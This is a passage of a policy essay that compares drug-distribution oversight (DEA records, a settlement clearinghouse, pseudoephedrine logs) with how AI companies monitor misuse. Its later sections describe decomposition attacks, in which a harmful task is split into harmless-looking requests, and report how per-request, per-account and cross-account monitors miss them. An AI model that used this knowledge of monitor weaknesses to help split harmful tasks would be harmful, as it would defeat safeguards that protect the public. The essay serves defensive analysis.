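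Defining topics by meaning reduces this problem, much as listing a chemical family does. Anthropic trained its weapons classifiers on examples generated from written rules about which subjects are allowed and which are forbidden. The classifier is meant to recognize a forbidden subject however the user phrases it, but it works less well when no single request contains one.

An AI company can change its list faster than the DEA can. If researchers find a new way to misuse a model, the company can add the topic the same afternoon, without two years of notices and comments. But those notices give people a chance to object, whereas a biologist whose subject is added to a private list may only notice that the model has become less helpful. A company could publish the general subjects on its list, which mostly appear on government lists anyway, and withhold the details that would help someone evade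 detection, as the UN does with its surveillance list. It should also have someone answer researchers' complaints.

Cloud companies that offer other developers' AI models could be regulated much as the EU regulates online marketplaces. Such a company may know little about what each customer is building, just as a marketplace knows little about each seller's stock. A law could require the company to have reasonable procedures for detecting suspicious use and to report what it finds, without making it liable for every case it misses.

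Topic lists are most useful for technical subjects that few people need to discuss in detail, such as how to make a listed nerve agent or how to help a dangerous virus spread more easily. Some honest experts work on these subjects, but few enough that the company could check each request carefully. The list should specify the kind of help as well as the subject, since any library has the history of nerve agents but not instructions for making them. The virology student's question about flu would then get a closer check and perhaps a more general answer, while the list wouldn't affect a student who asked how flu vaccines work.

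## Purchases split among several sellers

Suppose four distributors each allow a pharmacy 5,000 oxycodone tablets a month, and the pharmacy buys 4,500 from each. It receives 18,000 tablets, more than three times any one distributor's limit, and no distributor flags an order. A program like the one at Masters would not flag these orders either if the pharmacy bought the same amount every month.

The pharmacy may be honest. Pharmacies use several distributors to protect themselves against shortages and price changes, according to organizations that GAO interviewed. Since 2022, some have also done so because one distributor's cap can leave them without stock. In the example, a distributor doesn't know enough to question the pharmacy. If it knew about the other three, it would have reason to ask, but it still wouldn't have proof of diversion.

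DEA eventually receives all four sets of sales through ARCOS. According to DEA's explanation in the Federal Register, companies have until the 15th day after each quarter to report their sales. A sale on January 2 may therefore not appear until April 15, 103 days later. By then the pharmacy has bought at least 54,000 tablets. DEA also runs an electronic ordering system that records orders as buyers place them, but its data are incomplete because buyers don't have to use it.

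DEA's database of suspicious order reports can't fill the gap, because it holds only orders that a distributor already found suspicious. Slides from DEA's *Supply Chain Conference 2024* (2024) show that distributors also file many reports, about 388,000 in 2020 and 1.06 million in 2023. DEA had linked about 15,000 of the 2023 reports, or 1.5%, to an investigation, and about 337,000 were still pending.

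### DEA's look-up tool

Distributors had asked for years to see each other's sales. In 2017 their trade association asked the Justice Department for ARCOS totals that left out competitors' names. John Hammergren, then McKesson's chief executive, told a House committee in 2018 that only DEA "has visibility over the entire landscape". McKesson had neglected warning signs in its own records, so this was a weak defense, but it accurately describes the position of the four distributors in the example.

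In February 2018 DEA gave distributors a tool that showed how many companies had sold a particular drug to a customer in the previous six months. The SUPPORT Act then required DEA to share quantities too, and in February 2019 DEA released an enhanced version that lists how much each supplier sold, without naming the supplier.

A distributor that looked up the pharmacy in the example would see that four suppliers had each sold it 27,000 tablets over six months, for a total of 108,000. The distributor, which supplies 4,500 tablets a month, could then ask why the pharmacy needs 18,000.

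Distributors told GAO about several limits:

- They could look up only one pharmacy at a time, and each company had a single login. If a distributor had 5,000 customers and each search took two minutes, one employee would need about four working weeks to check them all for one drug.
- The tool gave the total number of tablets but not their strengths, although people abuse some strengths more than others.
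- It counted each warehouse as a separate supplier. A pharmacy that bought everything from one company with three warehouses looked like a pharmacy with three suppliers.

DEA replied that the tool was only meant to point distributors toward customers they should look into. The agency was willing to add logins and downloads but more reluctant to add detail, because distributors might use the data to study their competitors' contracts. In September 2019, it told GAO that it had put the changes aside to work on other duties under the SUPPORT Act.

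By November 2020, DEA was saying in the Federal Register that the tool let companies download the data in grams as well as tablets. GAO later closed its recommendation to fix the tool. Companies can learn a little about tablet strength from having both units. If the 108,000 tablets contained 1,620 grams of oxycodone, the average tablet would hold 15 milligrams. But the average would be the same whether the pharmacy bought only 15-milligram tablets or bought 81,000 of 10 milligrams and 27,000 of 30 milligrams, the strength that drew many buyers to Florida's pill mills.

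The tool uses ARCOS data, so the delay remains. But the SUPPORT Act makes distributors responsible for reviewing what DEA shares, so a distributor can no longer say it could not have known about the other suppliers.

### The settlement clearinghouse

The national opioid settlement provides for a faster and more detailed record. The *Distributor Settlement Agreement* (2022) requires McKesson, Cardinal and AmerisourceBergen to send their sales data to a clearinghouse run by an outside vendor. A panel oversees the vendor, with the states and the distributors choosing equal numbers of panel members. Vendor staff who work on the clearinghouse may not do other work for the distributors.

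The plan appears in the Clearinghouse Advisory Panel's *Controlled Substance Data Clearinghouse Request for Proposal* (2022), which invited companies to bid for the job. The distributors would send their data daily or almost daily, and each sale would include a product code identifying the drug's strength. The clearinghouse would also try to obtain pharmacies' dispensing records, including who wrote each prescription and how the patient paid.

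The distributors would also report sales of ordinary medicines, which could help clear honest pharmacies as well as expose dishonest ones. Suppose a pharmacy buys most of its stock from one distributor and uses a second mainly for painkillers. The pharmacy looks like a pill mill to the second distributor, because 90% of its orders there are for controlled substances. The pooled records might show that controlled substances make up only 15% of everything the pharmacy buys.

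Distributors must also tell the clearinghouse within five business days when they drop or reject a pharmacy over concerns about diversion. Once other distributors can see this, any that sells the pharmacy only controlled substances must consider dropping it.

To protect commercial secrets, the clearinghouse may show a distributor a pharmacy's total orders but not what any other distributor sold. This works poorly when there are few sellers. If the total is 9,000 tablets, a distributor that sold 4,500 and knows the pharmacy has only one other supplier can work out that its competitor sold the other 4,500.

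The total also covers only the companies that take part. If the fourth distributor in the example is a small firm outside the settlement, the clearinghouse records 13,500 tablets instead of 18,000. A second phase was meant to add other distributors and pharmacy chains that run their own warehouses.

The most ambitious part of that phase would have let the clearinghouse set limits for all the distributors and tell them to hold an order before it shipped. This would have required rules for dividing a pharmacy's permitted purchases among its suppliers. A shared limit would stop the purchases in the example, but it would make mistakes more harmful. At present, a pharmacy that one distributor wrongly cuts off can try another. If all of them followed the same limit, its patients would have to wait until somebody corrected the mistake.

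It is unclear whether the clearinghouse is operating as of late 2026. The Clearinghouse Advisory Panel wanted the first phase to begin in November 2023 and tentatively scheduled the shared limits for November 2025. On its web page *Controlled Substance Monitoring Program (CSMP)*, McKesson says it agreed to fund the clearinghouse, which "will be used" to collect data. Neither the states nor the distributors appear to have announced a working system or a case that the pooled data uncovered.

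### Pseudoephedrine logs

Pharmacies in most American states already share records of pseudoephedrine purchases fast enough to stop a sale. Under federal law, a store may sell one customer no more than 3.6 grams a day (about 146 of the common 30-milligram tablets), and a customer may buy no more than 9 grams (about 366 tablets) from all stores in 30 days. Buyers have to show identification, and the store logs the sale.

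The federal 30-day limit applies to the buyer, not the store, which makes sense because a clerk with only one store's paper log can't tell what someone bought at other stores. Federal law doesn't require stores to link their logs, but many states do, mostly through a system called the National Precursor Log Exchange. Before completing a sale, the clerk enters the buyer's identification, and the system adds up that person's recent purchases at all participating pharmacies. If the new purchase would exceed a limit, the system shows an instruction to refuse the sale. A clerk who fears violence can usually override the refusal, and the system records the override.

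Suppose someone buys 3 grams each on Monday, Wednesday and Friday, at a different pharmacy each time, for a total of 9 grams. A fourth pharmacy that checks only its own log would sell the person another box on Saturday, but the shared log blocks the sale.

The system blocked the sale of nearly half a million boxes in 2011, according to a 2013 GAO report on state controls. That figure may overstate how many boxes it kept from methamphetamine producers. Some of the buyers were probably people with colds who had lost count or were shopping for a family, and a person who tries four pharmacies in a day can account for four blocked sales.

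GAO concluded that the logs helped enforce the limits but had not reduced the number of methamphetamine laboratories. Producers got around the limits by "smurfing" (recruiting many people to buy small amounts) or by using false identification. If ten people each buy 9 grams in a month and give them to the same producer, the producer gets 90 grams and the system blocks none of the purchases. Linking the stores solved the problem of one person buying from many sellers, but not that of many people buying for one producer.

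The pooled records can still help investigators with that second problem. Jeffery Talbert and colleagues (2012) compared Kentucky's sales logs with police records and found more laboratories in counties where people bought more pseudoephedrine. A county's total can look abnormal even when every buyer is within the limit. The total doesn't show which buyers are supplying a laboratory, so the police would still have to look for other links, such as people who repeatedly buy at the same store within minutes of each other.

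### Split orders for synthetic DNA

Gene-synthesis companies make DNA to order for laboratories that study diseases or develop vaccines. Many check who the customer is and compare each order with the DNA of known threats, to avoid supplying someone who wants to build a dangerous virus. They usually do this separately, so when a customer divides an order among several companies, each company sees only its own part, as each distributor does when a pharmacy splits its purchases.

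Split purchases are harder to detect with DNA than with drugs, because the companies can't just add up quantities. A fragment may look harmless or also occur in an ordinary organism, and its significance may depend on fragments that other companies made. Somebody would have to compare orders across companies. That is difficult because customers often regard the sequences as trade secrets or unpublished research, and the companies may be in different countries.

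In 2024, researchers at MIT described a test in which 36 of 38 companies filled disguised orders for fragments of a dangerous virus. The test used more than one way of avoiding detection, so it doesn't measure how much of the failure came from splitting the order. But it does show that a customer turned away by one company could easily have found another.

Governments have done more about screening by individual companies than about shared records. Under an American framework from 2024, federally funded researchers were to buy from companies that screen their orders. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days, and the deadline passed without a new version. The White House's AI Action Plan, published that July, called for a way for gene-synthesis companies to share data about customers who may be fraudulent or malicious, but it did not oblige the companies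 to do so.

The United Kingdom's screening guidance, issued in October 2024, is voluntary. The European Commission's Biotech Act, proposed in December 2025, would make screening compulsory for some products and require sellers to report suspicious transactions. Neither appears to create a common record of orders. A seller can report only what it finds suspicious, and an order split carefully among several sellers may not look suspicious to any of them.

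### What pooling requires

Pooled records are useful only if the sellers can tell they are dealing with the same buyer. This is fairly easy for pharmacies, because DEA gives each registered location its own number. But someone who owns four pharmacies has four numbers, so a system that looks for large totals should also group pharmacies by owner. Pseudoephedrine buyers show identification, which links their purchases unless they use a false document or send a friend.

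The sellers also need a common unit. The federal pseudoephedrine limits are set in grams of the active ingredient, so a clerk can add up products that contain different forms of it. Opioids are harder to add up because a milligram of one can be much stronger than a milligram of another. A pharmacy might stay under a limit for each of three opioids and still buy an alarming amount overall. Doctors already convert opioid doses into equivalent amounts of morphine, and a pooled system could do the same.

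Sellers should share sales data before they share reports of suspicious orders. Distributors told GAO that it would be difficult to compare each other's suspicious orders because each company has its own test. If one distributor reports a pharmacy and another doesn't, the difference may come from their software. Sales data can be compared directly, because a sale of 4,500 tablets means the same thing whichever distributor made it.

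Every organization that could hold the data has a weakness. DEA has the legal power to collect all of it but took years to make good use of what it had. A vendor overseen by both the states and the distributors may be more neutral, but half of the oversight panel comes from the companies being monitored. The makers of pseudoephedrine medicines pay for the shared log, and their trade association has promoted it as an alternative to requiring prescriptions. This is a good reason to let outsiders study the log's data, though it doesn't mean the log is inaccurate.

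How fast the records must arrive depends on how much harm one sale can do. Most of the pharmacy and distributor associations that GAO interviewed saw little value in sharing suspicious orders in real time. A pharmacists' representative said that a single order would rarely matter much to public health, because "trends don't happen in a day". That view is reasonable for a pharmacy that buys too much every month, although 103 days is still too long. A record that arrived a week late would be soon enough to catch the pharmacy in the example before it had bought many more tablets, but a week could be too late for a DNA order that completes something dangerous.

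Competitors also need legal protection before they share customer records. They could use the records to fix prices or divide up customers, and an agreement not to sell to someone can break antitrust law. The *Distributor Settlement Agreement* reduces the risk of such an agreement by leaving each distributor to decide whether to drop a pharmacy. It also protects distributors from claims by the other parties if they act on wrong information from the clearinghouse, unless they supplied the error. American banks have had broader protection since 2001, when Congress allowed them to share information about suspected money laundering and terrorist financing without being sued for it, provided they follow certain rules.

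A shared system also needs to protect buyers from errors. If one distributor wrongly records that it stopped supplying a pharmacy because of diversion, the system sends the mistake to all the other distributors within days. The pharmacy should be able to see the entry, challenge it and have any correction sent to every company that received the original.

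## AI requests that are harmless one at a time

A pharmacy that divides its purchases among four distributors hides how much it is buying, but anyone with all four sets of records can add up the tablets. An AI user can also divide a harmful task into requests that each look harmless, which researchers call decomposition. The answers become dangerous when the user combines them, usually outside the AI service, where the company can't see it.

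Attackers already make requests that look harmless one at a time. In 2025 Anthropic disclosed a spying campaign in which attackers used its programming tool, Claude Code, against about thirty targets. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the attackers gave Claude small tasks that looked innocent, and that Anthropic uncovered the campaign by combining evidence from separate sessions. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) gives another example. The man who blew up a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025 had asked ChatGPT narrow questions, including whether fireworks were legal in Arizona, rather than how to build a bomb.

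Filters that judge one request at a time miss most misuse that is split into harmless-looking requests. For *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026) wrote 253 harmful tasks for AI agents, which are models that can use tools such as email and databases. A model split each task into about six parts, and three misuse classifiers judged the parts separately. They rated about 97% of the parts harmless. If a classifier flagged 3% of parts at random, it would flag at least one part in about 17% of the tasks, and that flag would look like a false alarm.

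### What a watcher would need to see

Decomposition is easier or harder to detect depending on where the user asks the questions.

| Where the user asks | What a watcher would need to see |
|---|---|
| One conversation | The conversation from its beginning |
| One account over time | Records of the account's earlier conversations |
| Several accounts | Records of many accounts, and a reason to link some of them |
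| Several companies | Records held by competitors, and a way to match their customers |

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) lists six kinds of evidence that could help a company detect misuse: the user's prompt, the model's first response, the conversation so far, the user's earlier conversations, other users' conversations, and background information about the user. A company may decide not to use all of them because of the cost, the loss of privacy, or the nuisance of identity checks. The list does not include records from other companies.

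### Why knowledge does not add up like tablets

Suppose some office workers are planning a surprise party for their manager, Maria. On different days, one of them asks an AI model which nearby restaurants have a private room for thirty people, how to make a chocolate cake without nuts, and what would keep a manager out of the office until six on Friday. Someone who saw all three questions, and knew that Maria has a nut allergy and a birthday on Friday, would probably guess that a party was planned.

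Counting questions would not reveal that people are planning a surprise party. An order for 10,000 oxycodone tablets is ten times as large as an order for 1,000, but ten questions about cake reveal no more than one. The party needs a place, a date and a pretext, and having several possible places doesn't make up for having no date. The planners could also use somebody's garden instead of a restaurant, so someone monitoring the questions would have to recognize different sets of questions as the same plan.

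An AI company may never see requests for everything an attack requires, because the attackers already know some of it. In *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (2024), David Glukhov and colleagues judge a series of answers by how much it improves an attacker's guess about something forbidden. That depends on what the attacker believed beforehand, which an AI company cannot know. A drug distributor doesn't have this problem, because an order of 500 tablets adds the same amount to a pharmacy's supply whatever the pharmacy already has in stock.

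A complete set of questions may also be innocent. The same three questions could come from someone arranging a farewell dinner, baking for a nephew with an allergy and hoping to repaint Maria's office on Friday. Similarly, a vaccine laboratory might ask everything an attacker would need to know about a virus, probably in more detail. If 1,000 researchers and one attacker each complete the same set, only about 0.1% of the complete sets belong to an attacker. The company can tell from the whole sequence what the user could now do, but it may learn little about what the user intends.

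### Watching one conversation

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, October 2026) is the broadest test of monitors, the programs that watch for misuse. It contains about 6,200 transcripts of AI agents at work. In some, a user splits a harmful task into smaller requests within one conversation, and others are harmless conversations for comparison. The researchers set each monitor to flag at most 10% of the harmless conversations, then measured how many harmful ones it caught.

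They also measured when each monitor raised its first flag. They gave credit only for a flag inside a "harm window", which opens when the agent first commits to something harmful and closes when it carries out the user's overall goal. Half of the windows in the decomposition transcripts were about ten messages long or shorter. These are the results for four monitors that ran on the same model:

| What the monitor judged | Harmful conversations flagged | First flag inside the window |
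|---|---|---|
| The current message alone | 78% | 33% |
| The whole conversation so far | 96% | 17% |
| The agent's latest action, in light of the conversation | 94% | 43% |
| Passages quoted from the conversation | 93% | 50% |

Having the monitors read the whole conversation cut the share of missed attacks from 22% to about 4%. But they usually flagged too early, often at preparatory steps that did no direct harm. The timing figures are somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose the best threshold after seeing the results. When they fixed the thresholds in advance, the share of well-timed flags fell by about 12 percentage points on average.

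The 17% makes the second monitor look worse than it is. It often flagged the user's request just before the agent's first harmful reply, which would still be useful to a company. When Pramod and colleagues allowed for this, it did about as well as the monitor that judged the agent's actions. Flags at preparatory steps are more troubling, because honest users take the same steps. Such a flag might justify a closer look at the rest of the conversation, but it would be poor evidence for a ban or a referral.

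The researchers also tested conversations in which the agent refused the harmful request. With most of the models they tried, monitors that judged the agent's actions still flagged between 28% and 48% of these conversations. The researchers count these flags as false alarms because no harm followed. A regulator might disagree, because a refused request can be evidence about a user, just as a reduced order was evidence about a pharmacy in the Masters case.

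All of these results come from artificial conversations. One AI model wrote the agent's side and invented its tool results, and no attacker was trying to fool the monitors. The 10% limit on false alarms is also very loose. A service with 100 million harmless conversations a day could meet it with 10 million false alarms.

Rereading whole conversations also takes a lot of computation. In a conversation of 20 equally long messages, a monitor that judges each message alone reads 20 messages. If it rereads the whole conversation after every message, it reads 1 + 2 + … + 20 = 210 messages, more than ten times as many. For a conversation of 100 messages, the total is 5,050.

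A company that runs its own model can avoid most of this rereading. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a small classifier that reads the main model's internal activity at every token and carries information forward as the conversation continues. With both set to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions, the classifier caught 93.1% of harmful passages and a separate language model that read the text caught 72.7%. With 64 simultaneous users, the classifier slowed the main model's text generation by only 0.6%, but it needed an extra processor. The test covered cyber misuse in general, so it doesn't show how well the classifier would catch a task divided into harmless parts.

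### Following one account over time

A user can close one conversation and continue the task in another. *Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) tested nine models on two harmful projects. When the user asked for everything at once, the attack succeeded 18.7% of the time. Spreading the requests over one conversation raised this to 26%, and giving each request its own conversation raised it to 37.4%. Two of the models were no easier to misuse this way.

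OpenAI's reviewers look at an account's history after something is flagged, so if every conversation looks harmless, nobody has a reason to check the history. A monitor for this case has to keep records of earlier conversations before it is clear whether they matter.

Brown and colleagues proposed a simple memory in 2025. It keeps up to 30 of the prompts from each user that a classifier rated most suspicious, and a language model reads them together whenever the user asks something new. They tested it with biology questions that safe models refuse and weak models get wrong. Their score is how often a monitor ranks a harmful case above a harmless one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Memory raised one model's score from 0.71 to 0.86, but it raised the score of a smaller model they had trained for the task only from 0.76 to 0.79.

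That is a real gain, but at 0.86 the monitor still gets about one comparison in seven wrong. It also produced many more false alarms when attackers mixed their harmful questions with a large number of ordinary ones. The method assumes that the company can trace all of an attacker's questions to the same user, and attackers have more reason to break this assumption than any other.

Magnet keeps a checklist instead. Experts list the parts that a harmful project requires. After each conversation, a language model marks which of those parts the AI's answers supplied, and the marks accumulate under the user's account. In the party example, a user who asks about the room, then the cake, then the cake again, has received two parts. Magnet flags the account once the marks cover a set share of the list. This suits the way knowledge combines, because repeated questions add nothing to the record and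 ordinary conversations don't dilute it.

On 336 test cases, a monitor that judged each conversation separately found 44.6% of the attacks. A monitor that collected the 20 most suspicious messages from all of a user's conversations found 72%, and Magnet found 75%. Most of the improvement came from looking across conversations, and Magnet's checklist added little. The checklist helped more when attackers flooded the record with repeated messages. At the highest level of repetition, the 20-message monitor found 43% of attacks and Magnet found 66%.

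About 95% of Magnet's flags were correct, but that rate would not hold in real use. If about half of the test cases were harmful, Magnet would have wrongly flagged between 3% and 4% of the harmless ones. On a service where one user in 10,000 is an attacker, only about one flagged user in 500 would be an attacker. Magnet also can't detect a project that no expert has thought to list, so it has the same weakness as a schedule of chemicals.

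Companies can also look for patterns without opening individual histories. In December 2024, Alex Tamkin and colleagues at Anthropic described Clio, a system that summarizes conversations, leaves out personal details and groups similar summaries together. Staff see descriptions of the groups, and the system hides groups that are too small. Clio helped Anthropic find a network of accounts that were producing spam, although no single conversation had looked like a violation. Hiding small groups protects privacy, but it would probably also hide a lone attacker with an unusual project.

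### Linking several accounts

Opening a new account often takes only an email address, so a company that wants to follow a task across accounts has to group them by something other than the name on the account. The company misses an attack if it fails to link the attacker's accounts, but if it links strangers' accounts, their separate questions may look like one dangerous project.

The monitor that Brown and colleagues described in 2026 scores each request with a classifier and groups it with requests of similar meaning from any account. When a group contains enough suspicious material, a language model reads the worst examples together and checks whether they belong to one attack. This step is rare, so about 99% of requests have almost no delay.

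The researchers hid attacks in simulated traffic. With ten harmless conversations for every harmful one, the new monitor caught between 81% and 87% of attacks and wrongly refused something in 2.4% to 3.1% of harmless conversations. An ordinary monitor, which saw one conversation at a time, caught 75% at a similar rate of false alarms. With a hundred harmless conversations for every harmful one, the new monitor caught 66% and the ordinary one 55%, with false alarms in about 1.5% of harmless conversations. The new monitor also caught attacks about 30% earlier.

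The gain shrank as the traffic became more realistic, and a rate of one harmful conversation in a hundred is still far higher than most services are likely to see. Six testers spent two months attacking the system, and the monitor unexpectedly also caught attacks that didn't involve decomposition, because people who try to trick a model tend to reuse their attempts in different accounts.

*TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) reported better results without any information about users. Its program learned to recognize parts of the same harmful project by their wording alone. It caught more than 76% of harmful projects, with false alarms on fewer than 0.2% of requests.

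Four months later, the same lead author published a harder test in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). The researchers collected 91 harmful programming tasks and 11,393 harmless requests for the same pieces of code that the attackers needed. They wanted monitors to refuse at most 1% of these harmless requests and 0.5% of unrelated ones. None of the ten approaches they tested could reliably stop attacks within those limits. TwinGate either blocked nothing or, when they relaxed the limit on unrelated requests, blocked 43% to 63% of those requests.

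Suppose three accounts each ask one of the three questions about the party. The accounts may belong to one planner or to three strangers. The company's records are identical in both cases, so any program that relies on them must treat both cases the same way. A more intelligent program can interpret the questions better, but it still can't detect who combines the answers.

Sun and colleagues also calculated the best a company can do when an attacker has one attempt and nothing distinguishes his accounts from honest ones. An attack needs several pieces, and withholding any one of them stops it, so the company does best to refuse requests for the piece that the fewest honest users want. If there are *D* honest requests for that piece and the company refuses an average of *B* of them, the attack succeeds with probability 1 − *B*/*D*. For example, if 20 honest users want the piece and the company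 refuses five of them, the attacker still succeeds 75% of the time. To be sure of stopping him, the company would have to refuse all 20.

The company does better if honest users return through accounts it recognizes, because it can then be stricter with new accounts. In the most favorable case the researchers examined, this stopped every attack while refusing 0.8% of similar honest requests. But it worked only against attackers with one attempt. With refusals held to 1%, attackers succeeded 37% of the time with two attempts and 92% of the time with sixteen. Each refusal helps an attacker work out what the monitor allows, but the company doesn't find out whether the person it refused was an attacker.

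These results don't contradict the success of the 2026 monitor by Brown and colleagues, who took their harmless traffic from ordinary coding and web sessions and did not match it to the attackers' requests. Grouping by meaning may work well for subjects that few honest people ask about, but badly for common programming tasks. For those tasks, a company needs evidence from outside the conversation, such as a verified identity or a payment method that is hard to replace.

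### Several companies

A user can also take each part of a task to a different company. The companies' threat reports, which describe accounts they have banned, show that some attackers use more than one model. OpenAI's October 2025 report described a Russian influence operation that used ChatGPT to write prompts apparently meant for another company's video model. Isak and Dressman cite reports of attackers who used several accounts, sessions or types of model to develop malware. Most of these people were probably looking for the best tool for each job, but anyone monitoring them gets just as incomplete a view as if they had divided the work to avoid detection.

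The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, announced in March 2025 that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The agreement does not appear to create a common record of customers.

Others want a permanent organization. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) proposes a sharing center for AI companies, like those that banks and power companies use for cyber threats, and says promises to cooperate need legal clarity and day-to-day procedures behind them. *AI Integrity* (2026) would have the Department of Homeland Security set up the center. The government would supply profiles of attackers, and the companies would report incidents and early signs of organized campaigns. The White House's AI Action Plan also calls for such a center, but *AI Integrity* objects that it covers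 industries that use AI and leaves out the companies that develop it.

A center of this kind would help with attackers whom somebody has already noticed. If OpenAI bans a group for developing malware, Anthropic could check whether the same group has Anthropic accounts. Several internet companies have worked this way since 2023 through a program called Lantern, sharing details of accounts involved in child abuse. But a user who carefully divides a task among three companies may not look suspicious to any of them, so they would have nothing to share. The distributors' clearinghouse avoids this problem because it collects records of every sale. The equivalent for AI would be a pooled record of what ordinary users ask, which is much harder to justify.

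Privacy law is one obstacle to passing on users' data. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025), a study of eleven providers, notes that the European Union's data protection law and California's privacy act both apply to AI companies. Under the European law, a company needs a legal basis for using personal data and must tell people what it does with it. A company could more easily justify passing on the email address of someone banned for a serious threat than the chemistry questions of someone who has broken no rule.

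Competition law is another obstacle to sharing warnings about customers. After seeing a warning, each AI company would have to decide on its own whether to refuse the customer, as drug distributors do. A 2015 American law gave companies some protection from antitrust suits when they shared signs of cyberattacks, but it lapsed for about six weeks in the autumn of 2025, and it was never meant to cover sharing questions about pathogens.

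The companies also have no shared customer identifier like a pharmacy's DEA number. A user may have a different email address with each company, and may use a work account with one and a free account with another. Payment cards, devices and internet addresses can help match accounts, but families share cards, and a university can share an internet address. A wrong match could attach a stranger's questions to an innocent person's record at every company.

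Finally, much of the evidence disappears quickly. OpenAI has normally deleted the requests that businesses send through its API after 30 days, and for some customers it keeps none at all. Anthropic's 2025 policy let it keep conversations that broke its rules for up to two years, and the classifiers' scores for up to seven, but this doesn't help if no classifier flagged the conversation. Even if every company agreed to share its records, those from the older half of a slow project might already be gone. And no company would have a record of anything a user got from an open-weight model.

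### A file on every curious user

Following accounts for months creates a record of what people have been curious about. A novelist planning a fictional poisoning would appear in it, as would a teenager who just saw a film about hackers. Pramod and colleagues, who build monitors, call a monitor "a surveillance mechanism over user interactions". Thieves can steal such records, and courts and governments can demand them. The company may also find uses for them that nobody mentioned when the user signed up.

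Keeping a monitor's memory short can make it more accurate as well as less intrusive. An early version of the 2026 monitor by Brown and colleagues kept ambiguous examples for too long, which caused false alarms. But a monitor whose memory lasts only 30 days will miss someone who works slowly, and the people planning the most serious attacks may be the most patient.

A company can also limit the record to a few subjects. For a checklist like Magnet's, it needs to store only which parts of which projects the AI supplied, and it can delete the text itself. Questions about divorce, religion or illness would not be recorded. The records would still be sensitive, but there would be far fewer of them, and a thief would learn much less from them than from the conversations.

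The third reply is that people need to review only extreme cases. Suppose a company marks an account for each of ten parts of a dangerous biological project it asks about, deletes each mark after 90 days, and sends the account to a reviewer only when it has eight marks. The novelist might collect two, which nobody would see. A vaccine researcher might collect eight in a week, and the reviewer could confirm where she works and close the case. An attacker who already knew three of the parts would need to ask about only seven, so the company would miss him unless it lowered the threshold and reviewed more researchers.

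Critics can fairly object that the company would still be keeping a record for 90 days, and that it could quietly add subjects or keep the marks for longer. The company could at least publish the general subjects, how long it keeps the marks and how many accounts its reviewers open each year. Under those conditions, the record seems justified for the few projects that could kill thousands of people. It is much harder to justify for ordinary hacking or fraud, where far more people have innocent reasons to ask and one success does less harm.

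## Registered buyers and verified AI users

A drug distributor always knows who is ordering, but an AI company often doesn't know where its users work. If it already knows where a vaccine researcher works, a reviewer can quickly clear her when she asks alarming questions.

A distributor must check a pharmacy's DEA and state registrations before selling it controlled substances. The distributor learns the pharmacy's name, address and line of business from these registrations, so it can estimate what the pharmacy should need. Suppose a pharmacy is the only one in a town of 3,000 people, and 2% of them fill a monthly prescription for 60 oxycodone tablets. The pharmacy needs about 3,600 tablets a month, so the distributor should ask it to explain an order for 20,000. If the buyer were anonymous, the distributor would have nothing to compare the order with.

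Registration also gives the buyer something to lose. If DEA revokes a pharmacy's registration, the pharmacy can't lawfully buy controlled substances from anyone, while a banned AI user may need only a new email address to open another account.

Registration can't separate honest pharmacies from dishonest ones, because both need it to buy controlled substances. The eight illegitimate pharmacies in the Masters case were registered buyers.

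Englewood Specialty Pharmacy shows why a license isn't enough reason to trust a buyer. According to Pillard, a consultant visited the pharmacy for Masters in November 2008 and reported that it seemed to sell more narcotics than it admitted. DEA concluded that Masters should have reported the pharmacy's later orders that were unusually large, because Masters already had strong evidence that Englewood had lied to get drugs.

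### Verified access for security work

Anthropic and OpenAI run verified-access programs for computer security, which give extra help to users whose identity and purpose the company has checked. OpenAI began its program in February 2026 and expanded it that spring to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*. Anthropic gave its strongest hacking model to a small group of organizations in April, then announced plans for wider access in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026).

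Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program has had three tiers since October 2026. Some of the work involves exploits, programs that take advantage of a software flaw, and red teams, which look for weaknesses in an organization's systems by attacking them with its permission.

| Tier | Work it allows | Who can apply | Maximum users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Analyzing malware, responding to attacks, confirming flaws | Individuals and organizations | No default limit |
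| Red Team Access | Authorized break-in tests, writing exploits | Organizations | 75 |
| Specialized Access | Authorized tests of critical systems, such as power grids | Organizations | 25 |

An individual has to show a physical passport or other government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organization gives its legal name, address and registration number. For Red Team Access, a testing firm can show an industry accreditation or a recent credit for discovering a flaw. A small firm without such proof needs a business registration at least a year old, two testers with professional certificates, public information about its services, and a recent contract, test report or client reference. Anthropic reviews applications for Specialized Access with the US government.

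OpenAI's Daybreak program has two tiers. Daybreak Blue reduces refusals for defensive work on some models, but its users get the standard safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra, the company's flagship. Daybreak Red covers break-in tests and exploits, reduces refusals on Astra, and adds models built for security work. The newest of these, GPT-6 Cyber, requires separate approval. OpenAI says individuals can normally apply only for Blue, and they must be adults with a paid plan, a verified identity and a physical security key.

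Anthropic and OpenAI continue to monitor verified users, as distributors monitor registered pharmacies. Anthropic normally requires participants to let it keep their data, and people review what its automated systems flag. It bans some activities in every tier, including extortion and the mass destruction of data. OpenAI's systems can still block or slow a verified user's request, or send it to another model. OpenAI's application form, *Trusted Access for Cyber の申請*, says the company does not expect its checks to prevent all misuse.

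The companies also try to prevent something like diversion. An earlier October version of Anthropic's page lists the risk that capabilities "could be diverted" among the reasons for turning an organization away. Under that version, Anthropic is also more cautious about organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. OpenAI forbids Daybreak users from reselling their access. Anthropic lets approved security firms use Claude for clients, but in a managed service the client receives only finished work, such as a report, and can't query the model directly.

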